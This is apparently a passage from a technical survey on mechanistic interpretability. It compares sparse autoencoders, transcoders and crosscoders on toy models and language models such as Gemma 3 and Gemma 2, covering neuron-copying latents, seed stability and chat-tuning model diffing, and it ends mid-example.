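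On artificial sums of manifolds, a single block recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of its matched shape, compared with about 53% for the TopK autoencoder. In InceptionV1, earlier work found separate latents for curves at different orientations, each covering a narrow range of angles. A single block stayed active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole loop. This supports the view that the separate curve latents came from the autoencoder's design, although the block could use up to 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. In DINOv3, another image model, the average block used only two to four dimensions even when 16 were available.

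*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) repeated the artificial test with 128 features, half of them curved. Blocks recovered 77% of the variance on average, compared with 36% for an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of parameters. Grouping the ordinary autoencoder's latents after training raised its figure to as much as 65%, but only 59% when some features tended to occur together.

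Some manifolds were still split, usually between two nearly perpendicular blocks. Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent this, and raising $k$ made it worse. Each data point contained four features, and when eight blocks could fire, every feature was split among several blocks. A selection rule that stops overlapping blocks from firing together raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

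## A transformer with known units: autoencoder against transcoder

The comparisons so far mostly varied how a dictionary selects its latents, and each dictionary reconstructed its own input. A transcoder instead takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. An autoencoder trained on the MLP's output has the same target, but it also takes that target as its input. It can therefore group MLP inputs only by the outputs they produce, while the transcoder must also learn which properties of the inputs produce those outputs.

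### Two neurons with similar outputs

Suppose an MLP has one neuron for "loud" and another for "firework", and both make the next word more likely to be "bang". Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of "loud" and "firework" in the MLP's input. Neuron $i$ has the activation $\text{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$, so it fires only when $x_i$ is above 0.5. The neurons write along the unit vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, which are 20 degrees apart.

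If each method has only one latent for both neurons, and no decoder bias, these are the lowest squared errors it can reach on three equally common inputs:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | MLP output | Autoencoder error | Transcoder error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $v_1$ | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| $(0, 1)$ | $v_2$ | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Average | | 0.02 | 0.24 |

Both latents point halfway between $v_1$ and $v_2$. The autoencoder's latent fires whenever the MLP writes either direction. The transcoder's pre-activation is a linear function of the input plus a bias, so its value on the third input, the weak mixture, must be the average of its values on the first two. A transcoder latent that fires for "loud" and for "firework" therefore also fires on the mixture, where the MLP writes nothing.

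A second latent brings the error to zero for both methods, but that reduces the transcoder's error by 0.24 and the autoencoder's by only 0.02. If latents are scarce, the autoencoder will probably use the second one for something else and keep a single latent for "something that leads to bang". If $v_1$ and $v_2$ were identical, no autoencoder on the output could separate the two neurons, however wide it was.

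The merged latent correctly describes the MLP's output, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a way to keep such latents and still learn what causes them. The method trains one autoencoder on the MLP's input and another on its output, with an extra loss term that favors sparse connections between them. In the example, the output autoencoder could keep its "bang" latent, and two input latents would connect to it.

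### A model with known neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model whose MLP neurons provide a known set of units to compare latents with. It has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight with the highest activations on each token. Its output is therefore

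$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} \text{ReLU}(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i, \qquad |S(x)| = 8$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of active neurons. The key $k_i$ is the input direction that neuron $i$ responds to, and the value $v_i$ is the direction it writes.

These neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. In an automated test, a language model described each neuron from its strongest examples, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on new text. Its accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 0.5 for guessing. One neuron in the middle layer fires when a character has learned a lesson at the end of a story. But the neurons are "known" only in the sense that the MLP computes with them, and one neuron might combine two concepts or cover only part of one.

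Korznikov and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder and a TopK transcoder on the middle layer's MLP, both with 8,192 latents and $k = 8$. The mean maximum cosine similarity between the neurons' values and the latents' decoder directions was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also predicted the output better, with a normalized squared error of 0.01 compared with 0.038.

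For comparison, 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The averages don't show how many neurons each method found, but if each neuron were either recovered perfectly or matched only at chance level, the transcoder would have found about 62% and the autoencoder about 30%. In reality, some neurons probably fall in between. About 3.5% of the neurons never or almost never fire, so neither method could have learned their values from the data.

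### Target or sparsity rule

The researchers repeated the comparison with other values of $k$ and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka training, using three seeds for each setting:

| Setting | Transcoder similarity | Autoencoder similarity | Transcoder error | Autoencoder error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 4$ | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| TopK, $k = 8$ | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| TopK, $k = 16$ | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
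| BatchTopK, $k = 8$ | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Matryoshka, $k = 8$ | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

The worst transcoder recovered the values better than the best autoencoder. The similarities varied by less than 0.001 between seeds, so seed noise can't explain the gap. (A stable average doesn't mean that the runs found the same neurons.)

Replacing the autoencoder with a transcoder raised the similarity by between 0.19 and 0.29. Replacing TopK with BatchTopK lowered it by 0.01 for the transcoder and 0.05 for the autoencoder. The training target therefore mattered much more than whether latents competed within a token or across a batch. Matryoshka training lowered the transcoder's similarity by 0.15, but it changes the loss as well as the selection rule. The experiment didn't include JumpReLU or an L1 penalty, which differ more from TopK than BatchTopK does.

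Matryoshka did poorly here, although it did well in the absorption tests. Its nested loss encourages the early latents to cover several neurons each. That can help when the features form a hierarchy, but this MLP has a flat list of 8,192 units.

The effect of $k$ also partly differs from what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found. At $k = 4$, both methods did worse, which is expected if latents mix features when too few can fire. At $k = 16$, twice the true number, both did slightly better than at $k = 8$. The extra latents may make up for errors in choosing the first eight, or an average of best matches may be too coarse to detect the damage from a high $k$.

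### Why the autoencoder misses the neurons

Korznikov and colleagues find the result surprising because the autoencoder seems to have the easier task. It receives its target as input, and the target is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list, which matches the assumption behind sparse autoencoders. They suggest that an autoencoder can reach a low error with directions that are geometrically convenient but unrelated to how the MLP works. A transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's behavior across its inputs, which they believe rules out such solutions.

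This explanation is incomplete, because the autoencoder's error was almost four times as high as the transcoder's, and its directions weren't especially convenient for reconstruction either. The encoder is a more likely cause. Even if the decoder contained all the true values, a one-layer encoder would still have to work out from 256 numbers which eight of 8,192 neurons produced them. This is the amortisation gap described in the last section.

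A rough calculation shows how hard that is. Suppose the values are random unit vectors and the encoder uses those same vectors. Seven neurons fire with strength 1 and an eighth with strength 0.5. Because the vectors overlap, about a dozen inactive neurons would typically have a higher pre-activation than the eighth neuron, so TopK would choose the wrong latents. A transcoder avoids this by copying the keys, which select the right eight neurons.

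If the encoder is the problem, a deeper encoder should help the autoencoder recover more values. Another test would be to initialize the autoencoder's decoder with the true values. If training moved them away, that would mean the objective favors other directions, and if they stayed in place, the problem would be the usual random initialization.

A transcoder that predicts the output well doesn't necessarily use the MLP's own units, either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites Chris Olah's warning that a transcoder may predict a network's output through a different mechanism from the network's own. The Sparse Transformer results don't rule this out. With $k = 8$, the transcoder's error was 1%, yet its encoder directions had an average similarity of 0.564 to the true keys. Neurons that rarely activate may account for part of the mismatch, since they count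 as much as any other neuron in the average but hardly affect the error.

The survey describes one proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the MLP's. This trains the transcoder to match both the MLP's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input.

### An MLP that looks like a transcoder

The Sparse Transformer's MLP is almost a TopK transcoder. It multiplies the input by a matrix, keeps the eight highest results and multiplies them by a second matrix. A transcoder with 8,192 latents and $k = 8$ can reach zero error by copying the MLP exactly, so the test favors the transcoder.

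In reply, Korznikov and colleagues point to the other settings in the table. A transcoder with $k = 4$, $k = 16$, BatchTopK or Matryoshka training no longer has the same form as the MLP, yet its similarity was still at least 1.5 times the autoencoder's. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on an exact match in form. But all these transcoders still score each latent with a linear function of the input and keep the highest scores, so copying the neurons should remain close to the best solution. That may not be true for an MLP whose neurons nearly all contribute at once.

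The same researchers have trained a model that would allow a fairer test, an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons that imitates the sparse one with an error of 0.078. Each of its neurons draws 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. A transcoder trained on the dense MLP could not find the original units by copying neurons one at a time, but the 8,192 original keys and values would still provide an approximate ground truth.

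Reconstruction results from an ordinary network suggest that the shared form matters. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained ReLU autoencoders and transcoders on MLPs in FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. Both were trained to reproduce the MLP's output, with identical architectures and training setups except for their inputs. At a given sparsity, the transcoders were about as accurate as the autoencoders or slightly more so, whereas the difference in the Sparse Transformer was nearly fourfold. The latents could still differ greatly even when the errors are similar.

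### Transcoder latents in ordinary models

In the original transcoder paper, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents from a transcoder on Pythia-410M and 50 from an autoencoder on the same MLP's input, without knowing which model each came from. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the autoencoder's. Of the interpretable latents, 6 from the transcoder seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with 16 from the autoencoder.

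A plausible reason is the difference in reconstruction targets. An autoencoder on the MLP's input has to reproduce everything in that vector, including the identity of the current token, whether or not the MLP uses it, while a transcoder needs only the information that affects the MLP's output. The samples are small, though, and an autoencoder on the MLP's output might have given a different count.

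*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports a larger comparison using automated explanations, in which transcoder latents were significantly easier to interpret than those of autoencoders trained on the same model and data. This is consistent with the idea that transcoders separate causes that autoencoders merge, because a latent with one cause should be easier to describe. However, a higher average score doesn't show which latents changed, or whether the transcoder learned new latents or cleaner versions of the same ones.

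There is little evidence on whether transcoders also have less absorption. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their autoencoders on MLP outputs, but most earlier uses of the absorption test were on the residual stream, and it may not work well elsewhere.

### Skip transcoders

Paulo and colleagues also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from the MLP's input to its predicted output. With TopK, its prediction is

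$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The new matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ can reproduce any part of the MLP that behaves linearly, without using a latent. Skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than plain ones, and their latents were equally interpretable.

Equal interpretability doesn't mean that the latents are the same. Take an MLP that reads a single number $x$ and outputs $|x|$. A plain transcoder needs one latent for positive $x$ and another for negative $x$. With a skip path that contributes $-x$, one latent is enough, because

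$$|x| = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x$$

This latent fires only when $x$ is positive, and no latent represents negative $x$. A skip path that contributes $+x$ works equally well with a single latent for negative $x$. A sparsity penalty would favor using the latent for whichever sign is rarer.

A skip transcoder's latents therefore describe how the MLP differs from a linear map, and the choice of linear map affects what the latents have to represent. Someone who looks only at the latents could conclude that the MLP ignores negative inputs. The skip path is easy to include in a circuit because it is linear, but it is dense, so it doesn't divide its contribution into interpretable parts.

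### Measuring the overlap

No one seems to have published a count of how many latents an autoencoder and a transcoder share on the same MLP. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues left the comparison to future work. The strict definition of a shared latent doesn't apply here because it also compares encoder directions, and the two encoders take inputs from different spaces.

Decoder directions can be compared, but they could exaggerate the overlap between the autoencoder's latents and the transcoder's. In the "bang" example, the autoencoder's merged latent has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to both $v_1$ and $v_2$. Nearest-neighbor matching would match it almost perfectly to each of the transcoder's two latents, although it fires on twice as many inputs as either.

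A related experiment gives some evidence that the target can change latents more than the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares ordinary autoencoders with ones trained to preserve the model's final output. The latter learned directions mostly unlike those of ordinary autoencoders, but their directions also differed greatly between seeds, so this result alone is weak evidence of the target's effect.

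A third kind of autoencoder also had to preserve the activations in later layers. Its latents were similar across seeds, as were those of the ordinary autoencoders. But the similarities between the two kinds' latents formed two groups, one high and one low. The training target therefore seems to have changed some latents and left others mostly unchanged. The same might be true of transcoders.

Any count of the latents that an autoencoder and a transcoder share on an MLP would need a baseline from repeated runs, which can be very low on a large model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on one MLP in Gemma 3 4B, with about 262,000 latents and $k = 64$. By the strict definition, two autoencoders on the MLP's output shared 4.8% of their latents, and two transcoders shared about 8%. An autoencoder and a transcoder that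 shared 4% would therefore overlap nearly as much as two autoencoders do. In both kinds of dictionary, most of the latents that reappeared were close copies of single neurons in the MLP, so any latents that autoencoders and transcoders share are probably mostly such copies too.

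## Gemma's neurons: what TopK and JumpReLU transcoders copy and what they add

Researchers train transcoders because they assume that single MLP neurons are poor units for explaining a model. Transcoders trained on Gemma 3 4B learned copies of neurons, which casts doubt on this assumption. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already questioned it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they found that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as autoencoder latents, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore studied what transcoders add to the MLP's own neurons. This depends partly on whether the transcoder uses TopK or JumpReLU.

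### One neuron, two directions

The MLPs in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models are gated. Each neuron reads the input $x$ along two directions and multiplies the results:

$$g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x, \qquad a_i = \sigma(g_i)\, u_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth version of ReLU. The neuron then adds $a_i$ times its output direction to the MLP's output. Strong activations nearly always have a positive $g_i$, but $u_i$ can have either sign. With $g_i = 3$, the activation is about 6 when $u_i = 2$ and about -6 when $u_i = -2$, so in the second case the neuron adds a vector pointing the opposite way.

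When $g_i$ is large, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, so

$$a_i \approx g_i u_i = \tfrac14\left[(u_i + g_i)^2 - (u_i - g_i)^2\right]$$

A strong positive activation therefore goes with a large value along the sum of the two input directions, and a strong negative activation goes with a large value along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, each with one input direction and one output direction, so the 10,240 neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 units. A transcoder latent can't have a negative activation, so a full copy of a neuron takes two latents.

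They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions have high cosine similarity to the input and output directions, respectively, of the same neuron. They usually set the similarity threshold at 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the transcoders, the latents above the threshold formed a separate cluster.

Neuron features also fire on much the same tokens as their neurons. For the median neuron feature, the neuron's activation could distinguish tokens where the feature fired from tokens where it didn't at least 97.7% of the time. But on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fired about a third as often as its neuron, if the neuron counts as active when it is among the 32 strongest.

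### How common the copies are

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neuron features in 13 public transcoders. These are the results for four JumpReLU transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, each with about 262,000 latents per layer:

| Model | Share of latents, one layer | Share of activations, one layer | Share of activations, second half of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
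| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

The single-layer measurement uses a layer two-thirds of the way through each model and a threshold of 0.6, while the last column averages over many layers and uses 0.7. The claim "over half of late-layer activations" is therefore true of all four models by one measure and only two by the other. With the stricter threshold, the average was 51–55% for three Qwen models, 14% for the smallest Qwen model, and 25–35% for the Llama and Gemma 2 models.

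Neuron features make up a much larger share of activations than of latents because, on average, they fire more than ten times as often as other latents. Their share of the dictionary rises with model size partly because larger models have more neurons while the dictionary's width stays the same. This can't fully explain the share in Gemma 3 27B, whose layer has about 97,000 neuron features but only 43,008 units to copy, so some units must have several copies.

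To study width, the researchers trained their own TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with $k = 64$. The share of neurons with a matching latent rose from 78% at a width of 32,000 to 93% at 256,000, and was still 93% at a million. This measure compares only output directions, so it overstates how completely the transcoders copy the MLP. When the encoder also had to match, the number of neuron features rose from 8,100 to 14,200 and then fell to 11,500, well short of the 20,480 units.

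The sparsity rule isn't the only obstacle to copying every neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained an ordinary gated MLP to imitate the one in layer 17. It reproduced 72.6% of the original neurons when it had the same number of neurons as the original, but only 28.2% when it had half as many.

### Comparing derivatives

One way to check whether a transcoder shares the MLP's mechanism, and not just its output, is to compare their Jacobians. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, so it describes how the output would respond to a small change. For a transcoder without a skip path, it is a sum over the set $A(x)$ of active latents:

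$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i \in A(x)} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

where $e_i$ is a latent's encoder direction and $d_i$ its decoder direction. To compare two Jacobians, the researchers treat each matrix as one long vector and take the cosine similarity.

A toy model on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread illustrates how a transcoder can match an MLP's output while computing it differently. Suppose an MLP outputs the absolute values of 100 numbers, and one input $p$, with no zeros, is very common. A single latent that reads the direction of $p$ and writes the direction of its absolute values can reproduce the output on $p$ exactly. But the MLP's Jacobian at $p$ has 100 diagonal entries of 1 or -1, and its cosine similarity to the latent's Jacobian is only 0.1.

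On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. It was also about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other latents together.

A latent that summarizes several neurons can score as well on this test as one that copies a single neuron, even though the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum with one term per neuron. For example, suppose ten equally active neurons have input directions at right angles to one another, and output directions at right angles to one another. A latent that reads the sum of the ten input directions and writes the sum of the ten output directions, both scaled to length one, has the same similarity to the MLP's Jacobian as a copy of one neuron. The low score therefore suggests that the other latents mostly aren't summaries of this kind. They might still describe the effects of larger changes to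 the input, which the researchers didn't test. The comparison covers only JumpReLU transcoders, whereas most of the following evidence on random seeds comes from TopK transcoders.

### Retraining from another seed

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 that differed only in their seed, and counted latents as shared by the strict definition of Paulo and Belrose. They used one codebase for their main TopK runs and another for JumpReLU, in which they also trained some TopK transcoders for comparison:

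| Transcoder | Width | Shared latents | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, main code | 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| TopK, main code | 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| TopK, main code | 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |
| TopK, JumpReLU code | 262,000 | 28,000 | 14,000 | about 13,000 |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 | about 13,000 |

(The last two values in the final column follow from the overlap percentages in the paper.)

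In the narrowest TopK transcoder, 78% of the shared latents were neuron features, and nearly all neuron features were shared. Most of what this transcoder learned reliably was therefore already in the MLP. At a width of a million, 48% of the shared latents were neuron features. For JumpReLU, only about 20% were, which leaves about 54,000 shared latents that don't match any single neuron. The researchers acknowledge that they can't explain these latents, which weaken their broader conclusion that neuron features are the only latents with a stable counterpart in the MLP.

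JumpReLU's advantage over TopK is smaller than the table suggests, because far more of its latents were alive. In the JumpReLU code, about 202,000 of the JumpReLU latents fired on the test data, compared with 83,000 for TopK. About a third of the live latents were shared in both cases. In the main code, by contrast, nearly all of the 262,000 TopK latents were alive, but only about 8% were shared. The two TopK recipes thus differed more from each other than TopK and JumpReLU did in the same code. (JumpReLU also had a lower L0, about 30 compared with 64.)

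McDougall and colleagues' transcoders for this layer include repeated seeds for one combination of width and L0. Other researchers could use these to test whether the JumpReLU result holds in Gemma Scope 2 and whether the unshared latents lie in a common subspace, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for autoencoders.

#### Autoencoders on the MLP's output

The researchers did a similar count for the pair of TopK autoencoders from the last section, which were trained on the output of the same MLP. An autoencoder reads from and writes to the same space, so they compared both its encoder and its decoder with the neurons' output directions, using a looser threshold of 0.5. Copies made up 4.4% of the latents and 19% of the activations. About 83% of the copies reappeared with the other seed, compared with 1.2% of the other latents.

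These figures imply about 11,500 neuron copies, not far below the 14,200 in the TopK transcoder of the same width. But the two counts use different thresholds. With the same threshold, the gap would probably be wider, as it was in the Sparse Transformer.

### Distance from the random start

Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the starting weights of two TopK transcoders with 262,144 latents and compared them with the trained weights. Training changed the encoder directions of neuron features more than those of other latents. The median cosine similarity between starting and trained directions was near zero for neuron features and 0.48 for the other latents, many of which were above 0.8. Neuron features fire more often and so receive more updates, but this didn't fully account for the difference.

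By contrast, in a JumpReLU transcoder with the same width and the same scale of starting weights, most live latents rotated far from their starting directions, including those that were not neuron features.

The sparsity penalty is one possible reason. TopK doesn't penalize a latent for firing, so the latent can keep a partly random encoder direction while its decoder adapts to whatever inputs happen to activate it. The researchers' JumpReLU penalty sends gradients to the encoders of active latents, which may push those latents toward inputs where firing reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. However, the two codebases also used different optimizers and learning rates, and the researchers saved the starting weights for only one JumpReLU run. The result may not apply to Gemma Scope 2, since its L0 penalty sends no gradient to the encoder.

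The TopK function alone doesn't keep latents near their starting directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders from random starts on artificial data with 3,200 equally common features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered almost none.

The same study shows that standard evaluations can fail to detect when latents have barely moved from their random starting directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers forced every decoder direction of a BatchTopK autoencoder to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The autoencoder still explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% after normal training, and its interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. A JumpReLU autoencoder trained without this constraint explained 80% of the variance after 5%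 of training, when most of its decoder directions were still close to their starts. The large rotations in the JumpReLU transcoder are consistent with this result, because Shabalin and Piotrowski measured encoders rather than decoders, and did so at the end of training.

#### Latents that start out dead

A latent's starting direction can also determine whether it fires. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations with a large average in one direction. In a ReLU autoencoder, up to half of the latents start pointing away from that average and never fire. In a TopK autoencoder, the same $k$ latents can be selected on every token, so nearly all the others may start dead.

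The size of the starting weights may also matter. In the JumpReLU code, wider dictionaries start with shorter encoder directions, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest this as a reason so many latents died there.

### Starting at the neurons

If TopK latents tend to stay near their starting directions, starting them at neurons should make them resemble neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski set each encoder direction to the input direction of a randomly chosen unit, plus a little noise, and set the decoder to zero. With about 262,000 latents and 20,480 units, about 13 latents started from each unit. After training, 92% of the latents had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start.

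Training mostly preserved an alignment that was already there, so the 92% isn't evidence that neurons are the correct units. In a version with $k = 32$, 69% of the latents still didn't qualify as neuron features, mainly because their decoders matched less closely.

The experiment shows that the training loss only weakly determines the encoder directions. With $k = 32$, the random start left 19.5% of the variance unexplained and the neuron start left 20.9%, although their encoders were very different. But the neuron start preserved the model's predictions slightly better.

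The researchers also built the connection to neurons into the architecture with a neuron feature transcoder, in which each unit has 16 latents that can fire only when that unit is among the most active. This transcoder left 22.1% of the variance unexplained at the same $k$. A transcoder can therefore divide each neuron's activity among several latents with only a small loss in reconstruction.

### Cross-layer transcoders

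Letting one latent write to several layers, as a cross-layer transcoder does, makes circuits smaller when several MLPs strengthen the same feature, but it can also hide intermediate steps. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, built a two-layer model by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A JumpReLU cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without ever using a second-layer latent. Four of its first-layer latents each recognized one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the second layer's answer doesn't depend on the XORs.

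The sparsity rule favors this shortcut. Suppose two layers each need an output of length 1, and the penalty is proportional to a latent's activation times the length of its decoder. Two separate latents add 2 units of penalty. One latent that writes to both layers adds only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ if the penalty concatenates its two decoder vectors before measuring their length. TopK counts it as one active latent however many layers it writes to.

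The crosscoder penalty described in the first section instead sums the lengths of the decoder directions, which would raise the penalty on the shared latent to 2. But a commenter on the post who tried this for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers.

In GPT-2, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active latents as later layers. Single-layer transcoders trained with a matching setup had about as many in every layer. This fits the toy model, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits.

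Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in public cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more closely a latent's encoder matched a neuron, the less the latent wrote to later layers, with correlations between -0.59 and -0.93 across layers and models. Latents unlike any neuron generally had more than 80% of their decoder's squared length in later layers. These latents could be shortcuts like those in the toy model, but a latent that correctly combined the work of several MLPs might also not resemble any single neuron.

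### What single neurons do not isolate

Transcoders most clearly outperform neurons at detecting word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", and found the latent and the neuron in the first six layers that best detected each pair. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each latent or neuron contained the pair. On Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the JumpReLU latents and none of the neurons. On Qwen 3 4B, it did for 21.7% of the latents from a TopK transcoder with Matryoshka training and 2.6% of those from a plain TopK transcoder, so the training loss strongly affects whether such latents appear.

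On 113 broader classification tasks, on topics such as sentiment and language, single neurons did at least as well as single latents on average in every model. But a neuron can do well on these tasks even if it responds to more than one thing. Paulo and colleagues note that autoencoder latents score much better than neurons on automated interpretability, even when only the most active neurons are counted. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test, neurons matched transcoder latents when a language model was given only the examples that activated them most strongly, but did worse across their full range of activations.

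#### A latent for "red"

A case study from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B shows how a latent can separate meanings that a neuron mixes. When the model translated the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons fired. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colors in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "ted".

A TopK transcoder had latents whose strongest examples contained only the word "red". The decoder direction of one of these latents was roughly a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions (cosine similarity 0.85). In the JumpReLU transcoder from Gemma Scope 2, the circuit for this prompt contained only neuron features of the three neurons, and one of them still mixed "red" with "transparent". This contrast may not be typical, since it comes from one prompt and the two transcoders also differed in training.

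#### Effects on the model

Replacing the MLPs with their most active neurons and a learned linear correction kept the model's predictions closer to the original than replacing them with transcoders did, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. The comparison somewhat favored the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to match the original predictions.

Latents that resemble neurons less closely can still affect a model's accuracy. In a transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B, researchers found 87 latents that contribute to addition, 63 of which closely matched neurons. Removing those 63 reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard them as artifacts of training. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%, which suggests that the 24 can partly make up for the loss of the 63.

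#### TopK or JumpReLU

Neuron features made up a larger share of activations in JumpReLU transcoders (about 47%) than in TopK transcoders (about 29%), almost regardless of width. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't fully explain how architecture affects this share. The two architectures were compared at different sparsity levels, and lowering $k$ also changed the share in TopK transcoders. A clearer test would train both with the same L0, starting weights and optimizer, and count neuron features only among the latents that still fire.

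## Gemma 2 before and after chat training: L1 against BatchTopK crosscoders

Chat training turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that answers questions and refuses some requests. A crosscoder trained on both versions might show which features chat training added, through latents that write only to the chat model. On Gemma 2 2B, most of these latents represented something that was also in the base model when the crosscoder was trained with an L1 penalty, but almost none did when it was trained with BatchTopK.

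### Sorting latents by decoder length

The comparison comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They sort latents by the relative lengths of their two decoder directions:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

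This is 1 if latent $j$ writes only to the chat model, 0 if it writes only to the base model, and 0.5 if it writes equally strongly to both. Latents above 0.9 are "chat-only", those below 0.1 are "base-only", and those between 0.4 and 0.6 are "shared". A chat-only latent can still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

Lindsey and colleagues had already sorted latents by decoder length in 2024, using an L1 crosscoder with a million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model. Most of the model-specific latents were hard to interpret.

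Minder and colleagues trained one L1 and one BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. The classification gave very different results:

| Class | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

### Complete shrinkage

Because the L1 penalty adds up the lengths of a crosscoder latent's decoder directions, it shrinks the latent's contribution to each model separately. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the latent contributes $c$ and $b$ to the two reconstructions. With a squared error, the loss is

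$$(1 - c)^2 + (0.3 - b)^2 + \lambda(c + b)$$

As in an ordinary autoencoder, each contribution ends up $\lambda/2$ below its correct value, or at zero if that would be negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the latent contributes 0.7 to the chat model and nothing to the base model, so its $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is 1 instead of the 0.85 that the correct lengths would give. Minder and colleagues call this loss of the base model's contribution complete shrinkage. The base model's part of the feature remains in the reconstruction error.

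The crosscoder could avoid the problem in this example by joining the two decoder directions into one vector and penalizing its length. Both contributions would then shrink by the same proportion, and $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ would stay at 0.85. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such a penalty produces no model-exclusive latents, so the three clear groups in the Claude experiment may be partly due to the choice of penalty.

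### Latent decoupling

L1 also has no preference between one shared latent and two exclusive ones. Suppose both models represent a feature with strength 1, and all nonzero decoder directions have length 1:

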